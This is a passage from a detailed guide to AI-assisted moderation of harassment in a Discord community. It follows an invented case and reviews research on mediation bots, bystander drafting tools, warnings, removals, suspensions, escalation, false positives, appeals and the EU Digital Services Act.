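Li and colleagues also had a small model play the Reddit users and continue the argument after the mediator's message. They report that mediation reduced toxicity, but their results table gives no figure for threads without a mediator, so readers can't see the reduction. The simulated users were about as argumentative with one mediator as with another. The models' messages were much longer and more formal than those written by human mediators.

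In *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?*, Cho, Liu and colleagues (2023) paid participants to play someone who had posted a controversial comment on Reddit and to exchange three messages each with a bot. Participants rated the GPT-4 bots as specific and fair. The bots had more trouble making them respectful or cooperative, and outside observers rated the bots lower on this than the participants did. The best prompt had the bot ask people to examine their own arguments. The exchanges were one-to-one, so they resemble a private conversation with an offender more than a reply in front of a crowd.

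Neither study shows what angry people do when a mediator joins a real argument. The Twitter and Reddit experiments did measure real behaviour, but they used simple canned replies, so a current language model might do better or worse.

Mediation can also be the wrong approach. Li and colleagues chose threads in which two users were attacking each other, where a mediator can sensibly ask both to see the other side. But Kit asked three people to stop and they carried on. A bot that asked everyone to acknowledge each other's concerns would be treating him as partly to blame.

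### Tools that help members speak up

A bot can also help a member defend Kit. This help is needed because an analysis of more than two million posts found that bystanders spoke up in only one in six Twitter threads and fewer than 40% of Reddit discussions. *Designing Psychologically Grounded Artificial Intelligence for Supporting Bystander-Based Cyberaggression Intervention* (2026) cites that analysis and introduces AllyGPT, which uses GPT-4o to draft replies for bystanders.

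AllyGPT first rates how uncivil a message is and decides whether it targets a group or a person. It then combines some of these five strategies: calling out the behaviour, correcting false claims, comforting the target, advising the target to leave, and changing the subject.

The researchers compared it with GPT-4o given a one-line request for a bystander's reply, and with a fixed reminder of Reddit's policy. Three psychology graduate students rated the replies to 996 real abusive messages from 1 to 5:

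| | Policy reminder | One-line prompt | AllyGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other users would like it | 3.50 | 4.14 | 3.98 |
| It could improve the discussion | 3.81 | 4.16 | 3.89 |
| It could change the sender's behaviour | 3.06 | 3.83 | 3.45 |

The one-line prompt scored higher than AllyGPT on all three measures. The raters liked its friendly tone and its use of "we", and they thought AllyGPT sometimes guessed at the sender's motives in a way that could start a new argument. AllyGPT scored better on the mildest messages, but there were only 46 of those. Nobody posted any of the replies, so the ratings are three people's predictions.

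AllyGPT's rules would also serve Kit badly. They rate messages without swearing, name-calling or threats as the mildest kind, and message 9 would be rated that way. When someone attacks an individual, the rules favour comforting the target and suggesting that the target leave. Kit might take a suggestion to leave his own server as agreement with Omar.

Qin, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging AI for Direct Bystander Intervention Against Cyberbullying*, tested whether people would use this kind of help. With their tool, EmojiGen, a bystander picks an emoji, such as an angry face or a hug, and a language model turns it into a reply that fits the conversation. The 90 participants had all said that they normally ignored bullying or did no more than report or dislike it. They spent about ten minutes on an invented social network with nine posts, each of which had one bullying comment.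 Half of them had EmojiGen:

| Average per person | With EmojiGen | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Comments supporting the target | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Comments confronting the bully | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The logs contain only 214 comments on posts from the EmojiGen group, or at most 4.8 each, so the true gap in supportive comments is probably a little smaller than the one in the table. The difference is still large, especially for confronting the bully, which people without the tool almost never did.

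EmojiGen helped with the fourth step in Latané and Darley's model, knowing how to help. Its users felt more confident, less anxious and more certain of how to help, but they didn't feel significantly more responsible for helping. Participants posted about 70% of the drafts unchanged. Some complained that the drafts sounded generic or fake, and a few were annoyed that the tool wouldn't write insults to the bully.

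The experiment may exaggerate what would happen on a real server. The participants weren't risking a friendship, and the EmojiGen group had just read a tutorial on the tool. Qin and colleagues also counted comments but didn't test whether those comments comforted a real target or stopped a real bully.

Even with those doubts, helping members draft objections is a more attractive use of a language model than having it play the bystander, because a member who chooses to send a draft knows the people involved and means the objection. On Kit's server, the bot could privately offer a draft to anyone who selects a message and asks for help. Nora, who watched in silence before joining in at message 8, might have used it to take Kit's side.

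### When to reply in public, and what to say

A bot's public reply probably won't reform the sender, so the reason to post one is its effect on the target and the people watching. Sasse and Grossklags (2023) tested responses to sexist content in an online experiment with 839 people. Deleting the content and answering it publicly both helped to create a safe space, but participants judged deletion less fair.

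Under the cost rule, the value of a public reply depends heavily on the audience. Suppose a reply prevents 14 units of harm if the message is harassment, but causes 4 units if it isn't, because it embarrasses an innocent person in front of friends. If p is the probability of harassment, the reply's average gain is 18p − 4. With the earlier invented values, it is better than a private warning only when p is above about 0.43, and worse than removal when p is above 0.50. If thirty people are watching and the reply also shows them that the rules protect Kit, its benefit might rise to 20 units. It would then be better than a private warning when p is above about 0.23, and better than removal at any p below 1.

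A public reply is therefore suitable when many people can see the harassment, the target has openly objected, and no member has defended them. Message 7 on Kit's server fits if others are watching, because Kit has asked everyone to stop and Jess has joined in anyway.

In other cases a different response is better:

- A private warning suits a first slip, such as message 6. It also suits cases where the target hasn't said anything, because a public defence could draw attention to someone who would rather avoid it.
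- Removal suits slurs and threats, which do harm for as long as they stay up. The bot can still post a short reply afterwards.
- Silence is usually best once a member has stepped in, since that member's words probably mean more to Kit. Language models tend to speak too often anyway.
- A reply is useless against a flood of automated accounts, because nobody is reading it at the other end.

For message 7, the bot could write: "Bot here. Kit asked to drop this, so let's leave it and get back to racing." The reply identifies its sender as a bot, relies only on what everyone has already seen, and suggests something else to do. It is also short, though an owner may have to instruct a language model to keep its replies short. The raters of AllyGPT's replies recommended a similar pattern of a friendly opening, a statement of the problem and a suggestion.

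Some other wordings would probably go badly:

| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Harassment is not tolerated on this server." | Raters found a fixed policy reminder robotic and unlikely to change anyone's behaviour |
| "Jess, you obviously want to hurt Kit." | It guesses at a motive, which invites an argument |
| "Sorry about Jess, Kit." | Apologies on someone else's behalf did poorly on Reddit, and this one puts Kit on display |
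| "Can't you all meet in the middle?" | It treats Kit as partly to blame |

The bot should post only one such reply per incident. If Jess answers that she was joking, the bot should alert a moderator instead of debating her in front of everyone. The moderator can then ask Kit privately whether he took it as a joke.

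## Warning, removing, suspending and handing over to a person

If Jess keeps mocking Kit after the bot's public reply, the bot and the moderators have stronger options. These differ in how much they protect Kit, how much they cost Jess and how easily a moderator can undo them:

| Response | For the target | For the sender | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt before posting | Never sees the message if the sender drops it | A moment's delay | Nothing to undo |
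| Private warning | May see the abuse stop, but not why | Some embarrassment, in private | An apology |
| Removal | No longer has the message in the channel | Loses one message | Restore it, though the chat has moved on |
| Suspension | Gets a break from the sender | Loses hours or days with friends | Lift it, though the lost time is gone |
| Ban | Gets lasting distance, unless the sender returns on a new account | Loses the community | Lift it, though friendships may not recover |

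*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) reviews research and concludes that no action works equally well for all users and contexts, which it gives as a reason to respond gradually.

### Asking people to reconsider

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week experiment with 219,052 Twitter users who had drafted a reply that Twitter's model judged offensive. Half saw a prompt that let them edit, delete or send the reply. They sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, edited 22% and dropped 9%. In a sample of the edited replies, only 37% were milder than the draft, and some people had just put asterisks in a swear word. About five in six prompted replies therefore went out at least as offensive as the draft.

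Even so, the prompted users sent 6% fewer offensive replies over the six weeks, and about as many replies in total. They also drafted fewer offensive replies after the first prompt, so its effect went beyond the reply that triggered it. But each time people saw the prompt, they became more likely to ignore it. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

A prompt can also reach the wrong person. Katsaros and colleagues note that people who feel they are defending themselves may find a prompt unjustified. Kit's message 10 would probably trigger a prompt.

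Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) reports that warnings and time-outs inside the gaming platform's live chat reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties from abuse reports by 6%, but it gives few details of the experiments. Roblox now also rewrites swear words automatically, so "Hurry tf up!" becomes "Hurry up!", and tells everyone in the chat that it has done so. This suits impatience better than harassment, because a politer version of an insult is still an insult and the target wouldn't know what the sender had really written.

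*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes an experiment in which Reddit showed people in 33 communities the community's rules while they drafted a post. People submitted 13% fewer posts, and those posts were less likely to be removed. But the number that moderators removed didn't change significantly, so the feature may not have saved moderators much work.

An ordinary Discord bot can't prompt people before they post, because it reads messages only after they appear. The closest substitute is Discord's AutoMod, which can block a message and show the sender an explanation written by the server's owner.

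### Warning the sender and removing the message

A warning can work by reminding people what they could lose. *Short of Suspension* reports a preregistered experiment in which messages about possible suspension reduced hateful language on Twitter, at least in the short term. A bot that gives such a warning has to follow through on it, so the owner should decide beforehand what happens after a second offence.

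The best evidence on removal comes from Facebook. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, analysed 412 million comments from the summer of 2022. A model scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. It deleted those above a higher threshold and warned the people who wrote them.

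Comments just above and just below a threshold are much alike, so a sudden difference in what their writers did next was probably due to Facebook's response. Other rules sometimes deleted comments below the line or spared comments above it, so the researchers used a ratio:

effect of deletion = change in later violations ÷ change in the chance of deletion

As an invented example, suppose crossing the line raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and reduced later violations by 0.06 per person. Each deletion would then prevent an average of 0.06 ÷ 0.5 = 0.12 violations. The actual estimate for first-time offenders over the following week was also 0.12. People just below the line averaged 0.23 violations, so deletion roughly halved the number.

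The reduction lasted at least four weeks. People commented less at first, but that effect faded. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also led other participants to break the rules less. This supports removing message 7 before Nora joins in, although a group chat moves faster than a Facebook thread.

Hiding comments without telling the writer had no significant effect on behaviour. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, found a similar result in two trials on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, with 100,000 users each. In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor hid offensive comments only after someone had reported them, and views of such comments fell by 12%, probably because most people had already read them. In a trial that began in 2023, it scored content with Perspective as soon as people posted it, and views of offensive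 posts fell by 95%. Neither trial reduced how much offensive material users posted themselves.

Grüning and Katsaros argue that senders need to know that the platform has acted. That is plausible, but their trials changed what people saw in their own feeds and didn't test how people react when a platform hides their posts. Facebook's deletions always came with a warning, so that study can't separate the effect of deletion from that of the warning. A 95% drop in views helps the target even if the sender learns nothing.

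Some direct evidence supports giving users a reason. Katsaros and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, which found that Reddit users who got an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed.

The sender and length of a removal message may matter too. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million removal messages on Reddit. People who heard from a bot were more likely to carry on posting within the rules than people who heard from a moderator's personal account or a shared team account. Longer messages were associated with more repeat violations, especially when the original post was harmful or illegal. Neither pattern proves cause, because moderators may write at length or step in personally when a case is already difficult. Still, a short factual note has no obvious downside, such as "This server's bot removed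 your message because Kit had asked people to stop." The note should also tell Jess how to appeal.

### Suspending and banning

*In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) describes an experiment that randomly varied the length of suspensions on Roblox in 2024. The violations included harassment, bullying and scamming, according to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*. The experiment excluded the most serious cases.

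| | 1 hour or 1 day | 1 day or 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Who | 511,304 users on their first violation in a month | 262,745 users on their second |
| Reoffended after the shorter suspension | 27% | 47% |
| Relative change with the longer one | 6.7% lower | 8.1% lower |
| Fewer reoffenders per 100 people | About 2 | About 4 |

The benefit faded. Three weeks after a suspension began, the share of people who had reoffended was 3.1% lower with the one-day suspension and 4.6% lower with the three-day one. Some of that difference reflects the extra time when people couldn't use the suspended account. Many apparently had another account, since the longer suspension cut reoffending by about a third or less while it was the only one in force. A suspension that people couldn't get around would have stopped reoffending completely during that time.

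Suspending people for a day instead of an hour reduced reoffending most among those with no earlier violations, by 12.6%, compared with 4.4% among those with five or more. A moderator who wants to suspend Omar for the first time therefore has some reason to choose a day over an hour. But the experiments compared suspensions only with each other, so they don't show that a suspension works better than a warning.

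By contrast, *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) found no significant difference in reoffending on Wikipedia between blocks of up to a day and longer ones. Within a month, 30% of people with longer blocks had left, compared with 24% of those with short blocks. Administrators didn't assign block lengths at random, and if they gave worse offenders longer blocks, that could hide a benefit of blocking people for longer. The Roblox result is stronger evidence on reoffending, but a small server should take the departures seriously, because it may lose someone who would have improved.

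Most research on bans concerns whole communities. Russo, Styczen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, found that banning a radical community helped lead people out of its movement, while quarantining it, a softer restriction, did not. Gleason and colleagues cite a study of Reddit's removal of 2,000 communities, after which 15.6% of participants left the site. Of those who stayed, 6.6% became less toxic and 5% became more toxic.

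These findings have little bearing on removing one person from a group of friends. The main reason to ban someone from Kit's server is to protect Kit, and a moderator should make that decision after shorter measures have failed or when the conduct is too dangerous to risk again.

### Trying to talk people round

A bot could talk to the sender instead of punishing them. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tested this in seven large Reddit communities between August 2023 and April 2024. They invited people whose comments had been removed and had scored high for toxicity on Perspective. About 12% accepted, giving 893 participants. The researchers randomly assigned them to a private conversation with a chatbot or to a control group that had no conversation.

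The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4. Some told stories or explained the community's norms. These early versions opened by asking why the person had written the removed comment, which often led people to defend it. One participant asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" The researchers then made the bots more casual and had them ask about online conversations in general, or about something the person wasn't proud of:

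| | Asked about the removed comment | Asked broader questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with some reflection | 12% | 34% |

Overall, 21% of the conversations contained some hostility, and 21% of participants reflected on their conduct. Some described loneliness or asked for advice. The gentler approach looks much better, but fewer people accepted its invitations, so neither version produced more than about three reflective conversations per 100 invitations.

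Over the next four weeks, none of the chatbots made a significant difference, compared with the control group, to how toxic participants' comments were or how likely moderators were to remove another of their comments.

Foote and colleagues suggest several reasons. People may have said what they thought the bot or the researchers wanted to hear, or they may have meant what they said but failed to follow through. Many already knew their behaviour was wrong, so discussing why added little. Those who had been most toxic beforehand were more likely to be hostile to the bot, so the good conversations may have been with people who had little to improve. The researchers also found no sign that some participants had improved while others got worse.

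The experiment could also have missed a small benefit. Twitter measured its 6% reduction among more than 200,000 users, and 893 people split between several chatbots is far too few to rule out an effect that size. Everyone in the control group had just had a comment removed too, so the experiment tested what a conversation adds to removal. Today's models converse much better, but a persuasive conversation doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. An owner can offer Omar a conversation with a chatbot, and should judge it by what he does in the channel afterwards.

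### Cases that must reach a person

The bot should escalate cases that depend on facts outside the chat, such as whether the sender knows where the target lives, even when there is probably nothing wrong. If escalation takes 3 units of a moderator's time, as assumed earlier, and reaching a real threat in time prevents 300 units of harm, escalation is worthwhile whenever the probability of a real threat is above 1%. "I'll kill you on lap two" in a racing chat should fall well below that if the bot has access to the messages about the race.

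The times below are suggestions for a server with volunteers in several time zones:

| Case | What the bot does meanwhile | A person looks within |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of violence, or posting someone's address | Hides the message, saves a copy and puts the sender in a timeout | 15 minutes |
| Sexual approach to a minor | Stops the sender posting and doesn't reveal who raised the alarm | 15 minutes |
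| Stalking, including contact from new accounts | Records each contact and doesn't confront the sender | 1 hour |
| Sexual harassment of an adult | Hides the message and privately offers the target help | 4 hours |
| Repeated targeting, or a pile-on | Holds new messages aimed at the target | 1 hour if it is still going on, otherwise a day |

If someone is in immediate danger, the moderator should contact emergency services and then the platform. The bot needs a second person to alert if the first doesn't answer, and a different way to raise the alert if the accused is a moderator. For the two most urgent kinds of case, the owner could allow the bot to keep renewing its five-minute timeout for up to eight hours while everyone it could alert is asleep. After that, the timeout should end unless a person extends it, but the alert should stay open.

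### What goes in the case file

A moderator who receives only message 9 will see a remark about quiet evenings. The file should let them understand it without searching the server:

- The message, its time, a link to it and the sender's account number, since people can change their names.
- The conversation on both sides of it, including anything that helps the sender.
- Any request to stop, and any earlier warnings or moderators' decisions.
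- What the bot has already done, and when that measure ends.
- What the target wants, if they have said.
- What the bot doesn't know.

For message 9, the file would show Kit posting the clip for laughs, his request at message 5 and the three insults that followed. It would also include message 10, with a note that Kit was answering an attack. The bot's score and suggested action should come last, so that the moderator reads the conversation first.

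Sexual images of children need different handling. Nobody should copy them into a file or forward them to colleagues, because possessing them can be a crime. The moderator should report them to the platform and the police and follow their instructions about preserving evidence.

### When the queue is too long

The invented server produces 244 flags a day from 10,000 messages. A moderator who spent two minutes on each would need about eight hours to review them. If the volunteers have two hours a day between them, they can review 60 flags, and the backlog grows by 184 a day. After a week it holds 1,288 cases, and a new case would wait about three weeks if the volunteers review them in order.

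The bot should therefore sort cases by possible harm and urgency, and combine alerts about the same incident, such as a pile-on. If the queue still grows, the owner has to narrow the rules that add cases to it.

An overloaded moderator may start approving whatever the bot suggests. With a precision of 18%, approving all 244 flags would mean acting against 199 innocent messages. A moderator who rejected every flag out of habit would be right 82% of the time but would sooner or later dismiss a real threat. Hiding the bot's suggestion until the moderator has made a choice should help. Tracking how long decisions take should also help, because a three-second decision on twenty messages shows that the moderator didn't read them all.

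Software can also approve a case automatically when time runs out. An owner should check what the bot does with unread cases, since some designs might publish the held message and others might carry out the proposed punishment, in both cases without a person's agreement. A minor case can close without action, but a threat should go to another person.

Extra moderators help when the owner can predict a surge in harassment. *Pride and Professionalization in Volunteer Moderation* (Seering, Dym and colleagues, 2022) describes how Discord prepared for attacks on LGBTQ+ servers during Pride Month in June 2021. Planning began in April, and about 60 experienced volunteers temporarily joined servers that together had more than a million users. The servers that received help reportedly coped better, but the study is based on interviews with people involved and has no comparison group. Many of the volunteers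 already described moderating as a second job, so an owner can't count on such help every week.

### What to offer the target

While a case waits for a moderator, the bot could help Kit by writing to him privately: "This is the bot. A moderator will look at Omar's message today. Would you like them to talk to him, keep him away from you here, or leave it? You don't have to decide now." Kit then knows when to expect a person and doesn't have to argue his case in front of the group.

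Muting Omar would spare Kit the notifications without drawing attention. Blocking is firmer and can stop private messages, but other members may still see what Omar posts about Kit. Blocking a stalker can also prompt them to make contact from a new account, so a person should talk through the options with the victim before the bot recommends one.

Kit should save evidence before he blocks anyone, and the bot should copy a message before removing it. Useful records include the date, the account and the surrounding conversation. Kit shouldn't have to reread all the messages to prove his case, so he could ask a friend or a moderator to collect the evidence. He may need it later to report the harassment to the platform, the police or an employer.

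The moderator should give Kit's choice a lot of weight but can't always follow it. If Omar has threatened other people, or a child is at risk, the moderator has to act even if Kit would rather let it go, and should tell Kit so before he hears it from someone else. In an ordinary dispute, Kit might want only an apology, or a week without jokes about his driving. The moderator can arrange that, tell him what was decided and ask him a few days later whether the harassment has stopped.

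## When the bot punishes the wrong person

Kit gets none of that help if the bot treats him as the offender and puts him in a timeout for swearing in message 10. He would be worse off than on a server with no bot, because Omar, Jess and Nora could carry on while he could read every message but not answer.

Figures on how often this happens are hard to find. A log would probably show message 10 as an insult that the bot rightly removed. Nobody would count the removal as a mistake unless Kit complained and a moderator read messages 6 to 9.

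### Quoting and reporting abuse

People who quote abuse in order to report it face a similar risk, because their messages contain the same words as the abuse. In one documented case from news reporting, Facebook removed an Urdu-language post about the Taliban reopening schools and colleges for women and girls, on the grounds that it praised the Taliban. According to The Verge Today's *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups*, the appeal went into a special queue that had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers, and nobody reviewed it.

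Deleting a report can also destroy evidence. The EFF cites a 2020 warning from Human Rights Watch that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes is disappearing this way. The stakes are usually lower on a Discord server, but if Nora posts a stranger's threats to ask for help and the bot deletes her message, she loses her evidence and may get a strike.

According to leaked Meta documents cited by the EFF, the company's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This probably means that 77% of the Arabic content it deleted was nonviolent, not that it deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts.

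### Losing an account

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. The Board's first case about a permanent ban drew more than 750 eligible public comments, which its *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* summarises. Most came from people who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their own accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting sexual images of children. Others said a stranger had broken into their account and misused it. Some had lost friends, business contacts and income, and described damage to their mental health.

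The commenters chose to write in, and some may have deserved their bans. Their comments are good evidence of the harm a mistaken ban can do, but not of how common mistakes are. Discord's 8,200 mistaken bans are firmer evidence that such errors happen in large numbers.

People who keep their accounts may also start to censor themselves. If Kit doesn't know which word set off the bot, he may avoid joking altogether. In a 2025 joint declaration that the EFF quotes, human rights experts from the UN and three regional organisations warned that AI moderation risks the "homogenisation of expression", but did not measure this effect. In the Facebook study described earlier, commenting dropped only temporarily after a deletion.

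False positives can eventually hurt the targets of harassment too, because moderators may stop trusting the alerts. On the invented server, where 18% of alerts are correct, any ten alerts in a row have about a 14% chance of all being false. A moderator will see many such runs in a month.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a member sends 1,500 messages a month, all innocent, and the bot has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, one-twentieth of the 2% assumed earlier. Each false positive gives the member a strike, and three strikes in a month mean a ban.

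The expected number of wrongful strikes is 1,500 × 0.001 = 1.5. If the errors are independent and the expected number is m, the chance of three or more is very close to:

1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + m + m²/2)

The three terms in the brackets correspond to zero, one and two strikes. With m = 1.5, these outcomes have probabilities of about 22%, 33% and 25%, which leaves a 19% chance of a ban. If the false-positive rate is 0.2%, m is 3 and the chance of a ban rises to 58%. On a server with 200 such members, even the bot with the lower false-positive rate would ban about 38 innocent people in its first month.

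Expiring strikes help, but only if they expire quickly enough for the pace of the chat. These are the chances that the same member gets a ban at some point in a year:

| | 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.2% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes last all year | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Everyone starts afresh each month | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| Everyone starts afresh each week | 25% | 83% |

If each strike instead expired after seven days, the risk would be somewhat higher than with a weekly reset, because mistaken strikes on a Sunday and the following Monday would count together.

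The Oversight Board says strikes on Meta's platforms expire after a year. That may suit someone who posts a few times a week, but at a 0.1% error rate, a member who sends 18,000 messages a year would have a 98% chance of being banned, even with a limit of ten strikes.

Human review makes a bigger difference. Suppose a moderator rereads the strikes whenever a member reaches three, and cancels 80% of the mistaken ones. Then m falls from 1.5 to 0.3, and the monthly chance of a ban falls from 19% to about 0.4%, or from 58% to 2.3% at the higher error rate. But a moderator who approves every strike without reading it does not reduce the risk.

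Errors in a real chat are rarely independent. If Omar greets everyone with the same rude nickname, the bot may wrongly flag it every time. An average error rate can therefore hide a few members with a very high one. Suppose the rate is 0.02% for nine members in ten and 0.82% for the tenth. The average is still 0.1%, but the tenth member is almost certain to get three strikes in a month, while the others each have a 0.4% chance. Speakers of some dialects could face the higher rate.

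The simplest protection is to separate removing a message from punishing its sender. The bot can hide a message that looks like harassment, but the strike against the sender shouldn't count until a human moderator confirms it. Each mistake then hides only one message, and several mistakes in a busy week don't add up to a ban.

### The harm of doing too little

An owner could also reduce false positives by raising the bot's threshold for acting. Suppose this cuts the false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.1% but reduces recall from 90% to 60%. On the invented server, where 50 of the 10,000 daily messages are harassment, the bot would wrongly flag about 10 messages a day instead of 20, but it would miss 20 harassing messages instead of 5.

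Missed messages add up for targets, just as false positives do for senders. If Kit receives ten harassing messages in a month and the bot has a recall of 90%, the chance that at least one gets through is 65%. At 60% recall, it is over 99%.

Harassment that stays up can silence people more thoroughly than a mistaken removal. The Oversight Board cites a survey of women journalists in which 30% of respondents censored themselves because of online attacks and 20% withdrew from all online interaction. Journalists attract more hostility than most members of a racing server, so the figures may not apply there. Still, a target who leaves a group loses the same friends and conversations as someone the bot wrongly bans, but the records don't show the departure as a ban.

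The case before the Board involved this kind of failure. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta didn't review either threat promptly and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she happened to know. Someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. The Board upheld the user's permanent ban.

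The Board argued that the delay was also unfair to the account holder, because earlier penalties might have given him more chances to change. Meta had already restricted his account ten times, but those restrictions only stopped him from broadcasting live, and Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. The Board suggested a read-only period in which someone can't post, which is roughly what a Discord timeout does. A platform that has no penalty between a minor restriction and a permanent ban is likely to be too lenient for a long time and then impose too harsh a penalty.

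CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes coded language in an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The caption combines "6 million" with a juice-box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A bot whose owner has tuned it to avoid false positives could easily let that caption through.

For these reasons, the owner shouldn't judge a bot by its false positives alone. The rule described earlier counts both kinds of harm, and it lets the bot act on weaker evidence when a penalty is mild and easy to reverse.

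### An appeal that works

A penalty is easy to reverse only if someone reads the appeal. Many of the people who wrote to the Oversight Board said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board concluded that an appeal is ineffective if it repeats the same automated process with the same information.

If the bot wrongly puts Kit in a timeout for message 10, a usable appeal could work like this:

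| Part | What happens |
|---|---|
| Notice | The bot tells Kit privately and at once what it has done, when the penalty ends, and that no person has checked it |
| Message and rule | The notice quotes message 10 and the exact rule, and links to the conversation |
| Kit's side | He picks a reason, such as "I was answering an attack", "I was quoting someone" or "we were joking", and can add his own words |
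| Different reviewer | A moderator who had no part in the case reads the conversation before the bot's verdict |
| Deadline | A moderator answers within a day, or within four hours if Kit is serving a longer suspension |
| Restoration | The moderator lifts the penalty, cancels the strike and restores the message if Kit wants it back |
| Correction | The owner finds out why the bot made the mistake and looks for others like it |

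The ready-made reasons are based on the Board's proposal for labels such as "it's satire". They also give the reviewer something to check. If Kit picks "I was answering an attack", the moderator knows to read messages 6 to 9.

The deadline for answering an appeal has to be shorter than the penalty. A five-minute timeout will end before anyone reads the appeal, so the appeal mainly contests the strike. For a suspension of a day or more, a slow answer has almost the same effect as a refusal. If nobody answers by the deadline, the suspension should end automatically, except in cases involving threats, stalking or a child.

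A server with only one moderator has no second moderator to review an appeal. The owner could ask a moderator from a friendly server, or have a second language model read the whole conversation. That model could be allowed to grant appeals but not reject them, so its worst mistake would be lifting a deserved punishment. The owner should still check some of the appeals it grants, since a harasser can also claim to be answering an attack.

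Someone who loses access to a server must still be able to appeal. The bot should send the notice before it removes the person, because it may be unable to message them afterwards. The notice should include a contact that works from outside the server.

If Kit's friends saw the bot punish him, the moderator should not only reverse the punishment but also offer to say in the channel that the bot was wrong. One sentence is enough, and Kit may prefer that the moderator say nothing. The moderator should also delete the strike from any history the bot uses to judge his later messages.

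Many people never appeal, so correcting only the strikes that are appealed may leave other mistakes in place. Suppose the bot gives 200 strikes, 20 people appeal and 12 win. The success rate is 60%, but this shows only that at least 6% of all the strikes were wrong. The other 180 could include many more mistakes or none. If Kit wins because the bot ignored an attack on him, the owner should search for similar strikes and cancel the wrong ones without waiting for complaints. The owner can then change the rule or the prompt and check that the bot still catches real harassment.

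Targets of harassment also need a way to appeal. If Kit reports message 9 and the bot finds nothing wrong with it, he should be able to ask a person to review it.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, makes parts of this process compulsory for companies that offer online services in the EU, wherever they are based. The duties depend on the kind of service, as the text published by the Council of the EU sets out:

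| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Describe the moderation tools in the terms of service, including algorithms and human review | All online intermediaries |
| Give reasons for removing or demoting content, or suspending an account | Hosting services, which store what users post |
| Publish a yearly report with the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation | All online intermediaries except small firms |
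| Run a free complaints system and cooperate with out-of-court bodies | Online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, except small firms |

The reasons a company gives for a restriction must include the facts behind the decision, the rule or law at issue, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. The company must send the user these reasons by the time the restriction starts, if it has their contact details. Bulk commercial spam is exempt.

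People then have at least six months to complain. Anyone who reported content, including its target, can also complain if the platform decides to leave it up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. If a complaint shows that the original decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.

A user can also take the dispute to a certified independent body, at little or no cost. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform doesn't have to follow its decision. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but not Discord or Twitch, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

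These rules would probably do little for Kit on his own server. The DSA's platform duties cover content open to a potentially unlimited public. They exclude private messaging and groups in which a person decides whom to admit, but they could cover a server that admits anyone automatically. Discord (2026) accepts only that some parts of its service "may qualify as an online platform".

The duties also fall on the company that provides the service. Discord's DSA appeals cover decisions Discord makes because content is illegal or breaks its own terms. If a volunteer's bot bans Kit under a server rule against swearing, those appeals probably don't cover the ban, and Kit can appeal only if the server's owner chooses to allow it.

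Where the rules do apply, people use them a lot. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, puts this at about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested. As with the 12 successful appeals above, people chose which decisions to contest, so 30% is not the platforms' overall error rate. Still, the complaints system is clearly correcting many mistakes.

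Some users also abuse appeals. The DSA requires platforms to suspend the complaints of people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones, after warning them. Maynard, in *dsa appeals do they work*, counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, about 92% of them at YouTube. Platforms imposed only 438 suspensions for unfounded reports of other people's content. These figures are the platforms' own. It is hard to tell whether YouTube was stopping abuse or making legitimate appeals harder, because we don't know how many of those complaints were baseless.

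### The EFF and the Oversight Board on AI moderation

In 2020 the EFF argued that platforms should use the automation they had adopted during the pandemic only temporarily. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) accept on the EFF's behalf that automation is permanent and call for conditions on its use. The EFF wants automated systems to help human moderators, for example by sorting content for review, rather than replace them. It says companies should disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias, and let users explain the context of a removed post. It also wants human moderators to decide appeals promptly, and it opposes laws that would in effect force platforms to automate moderation.

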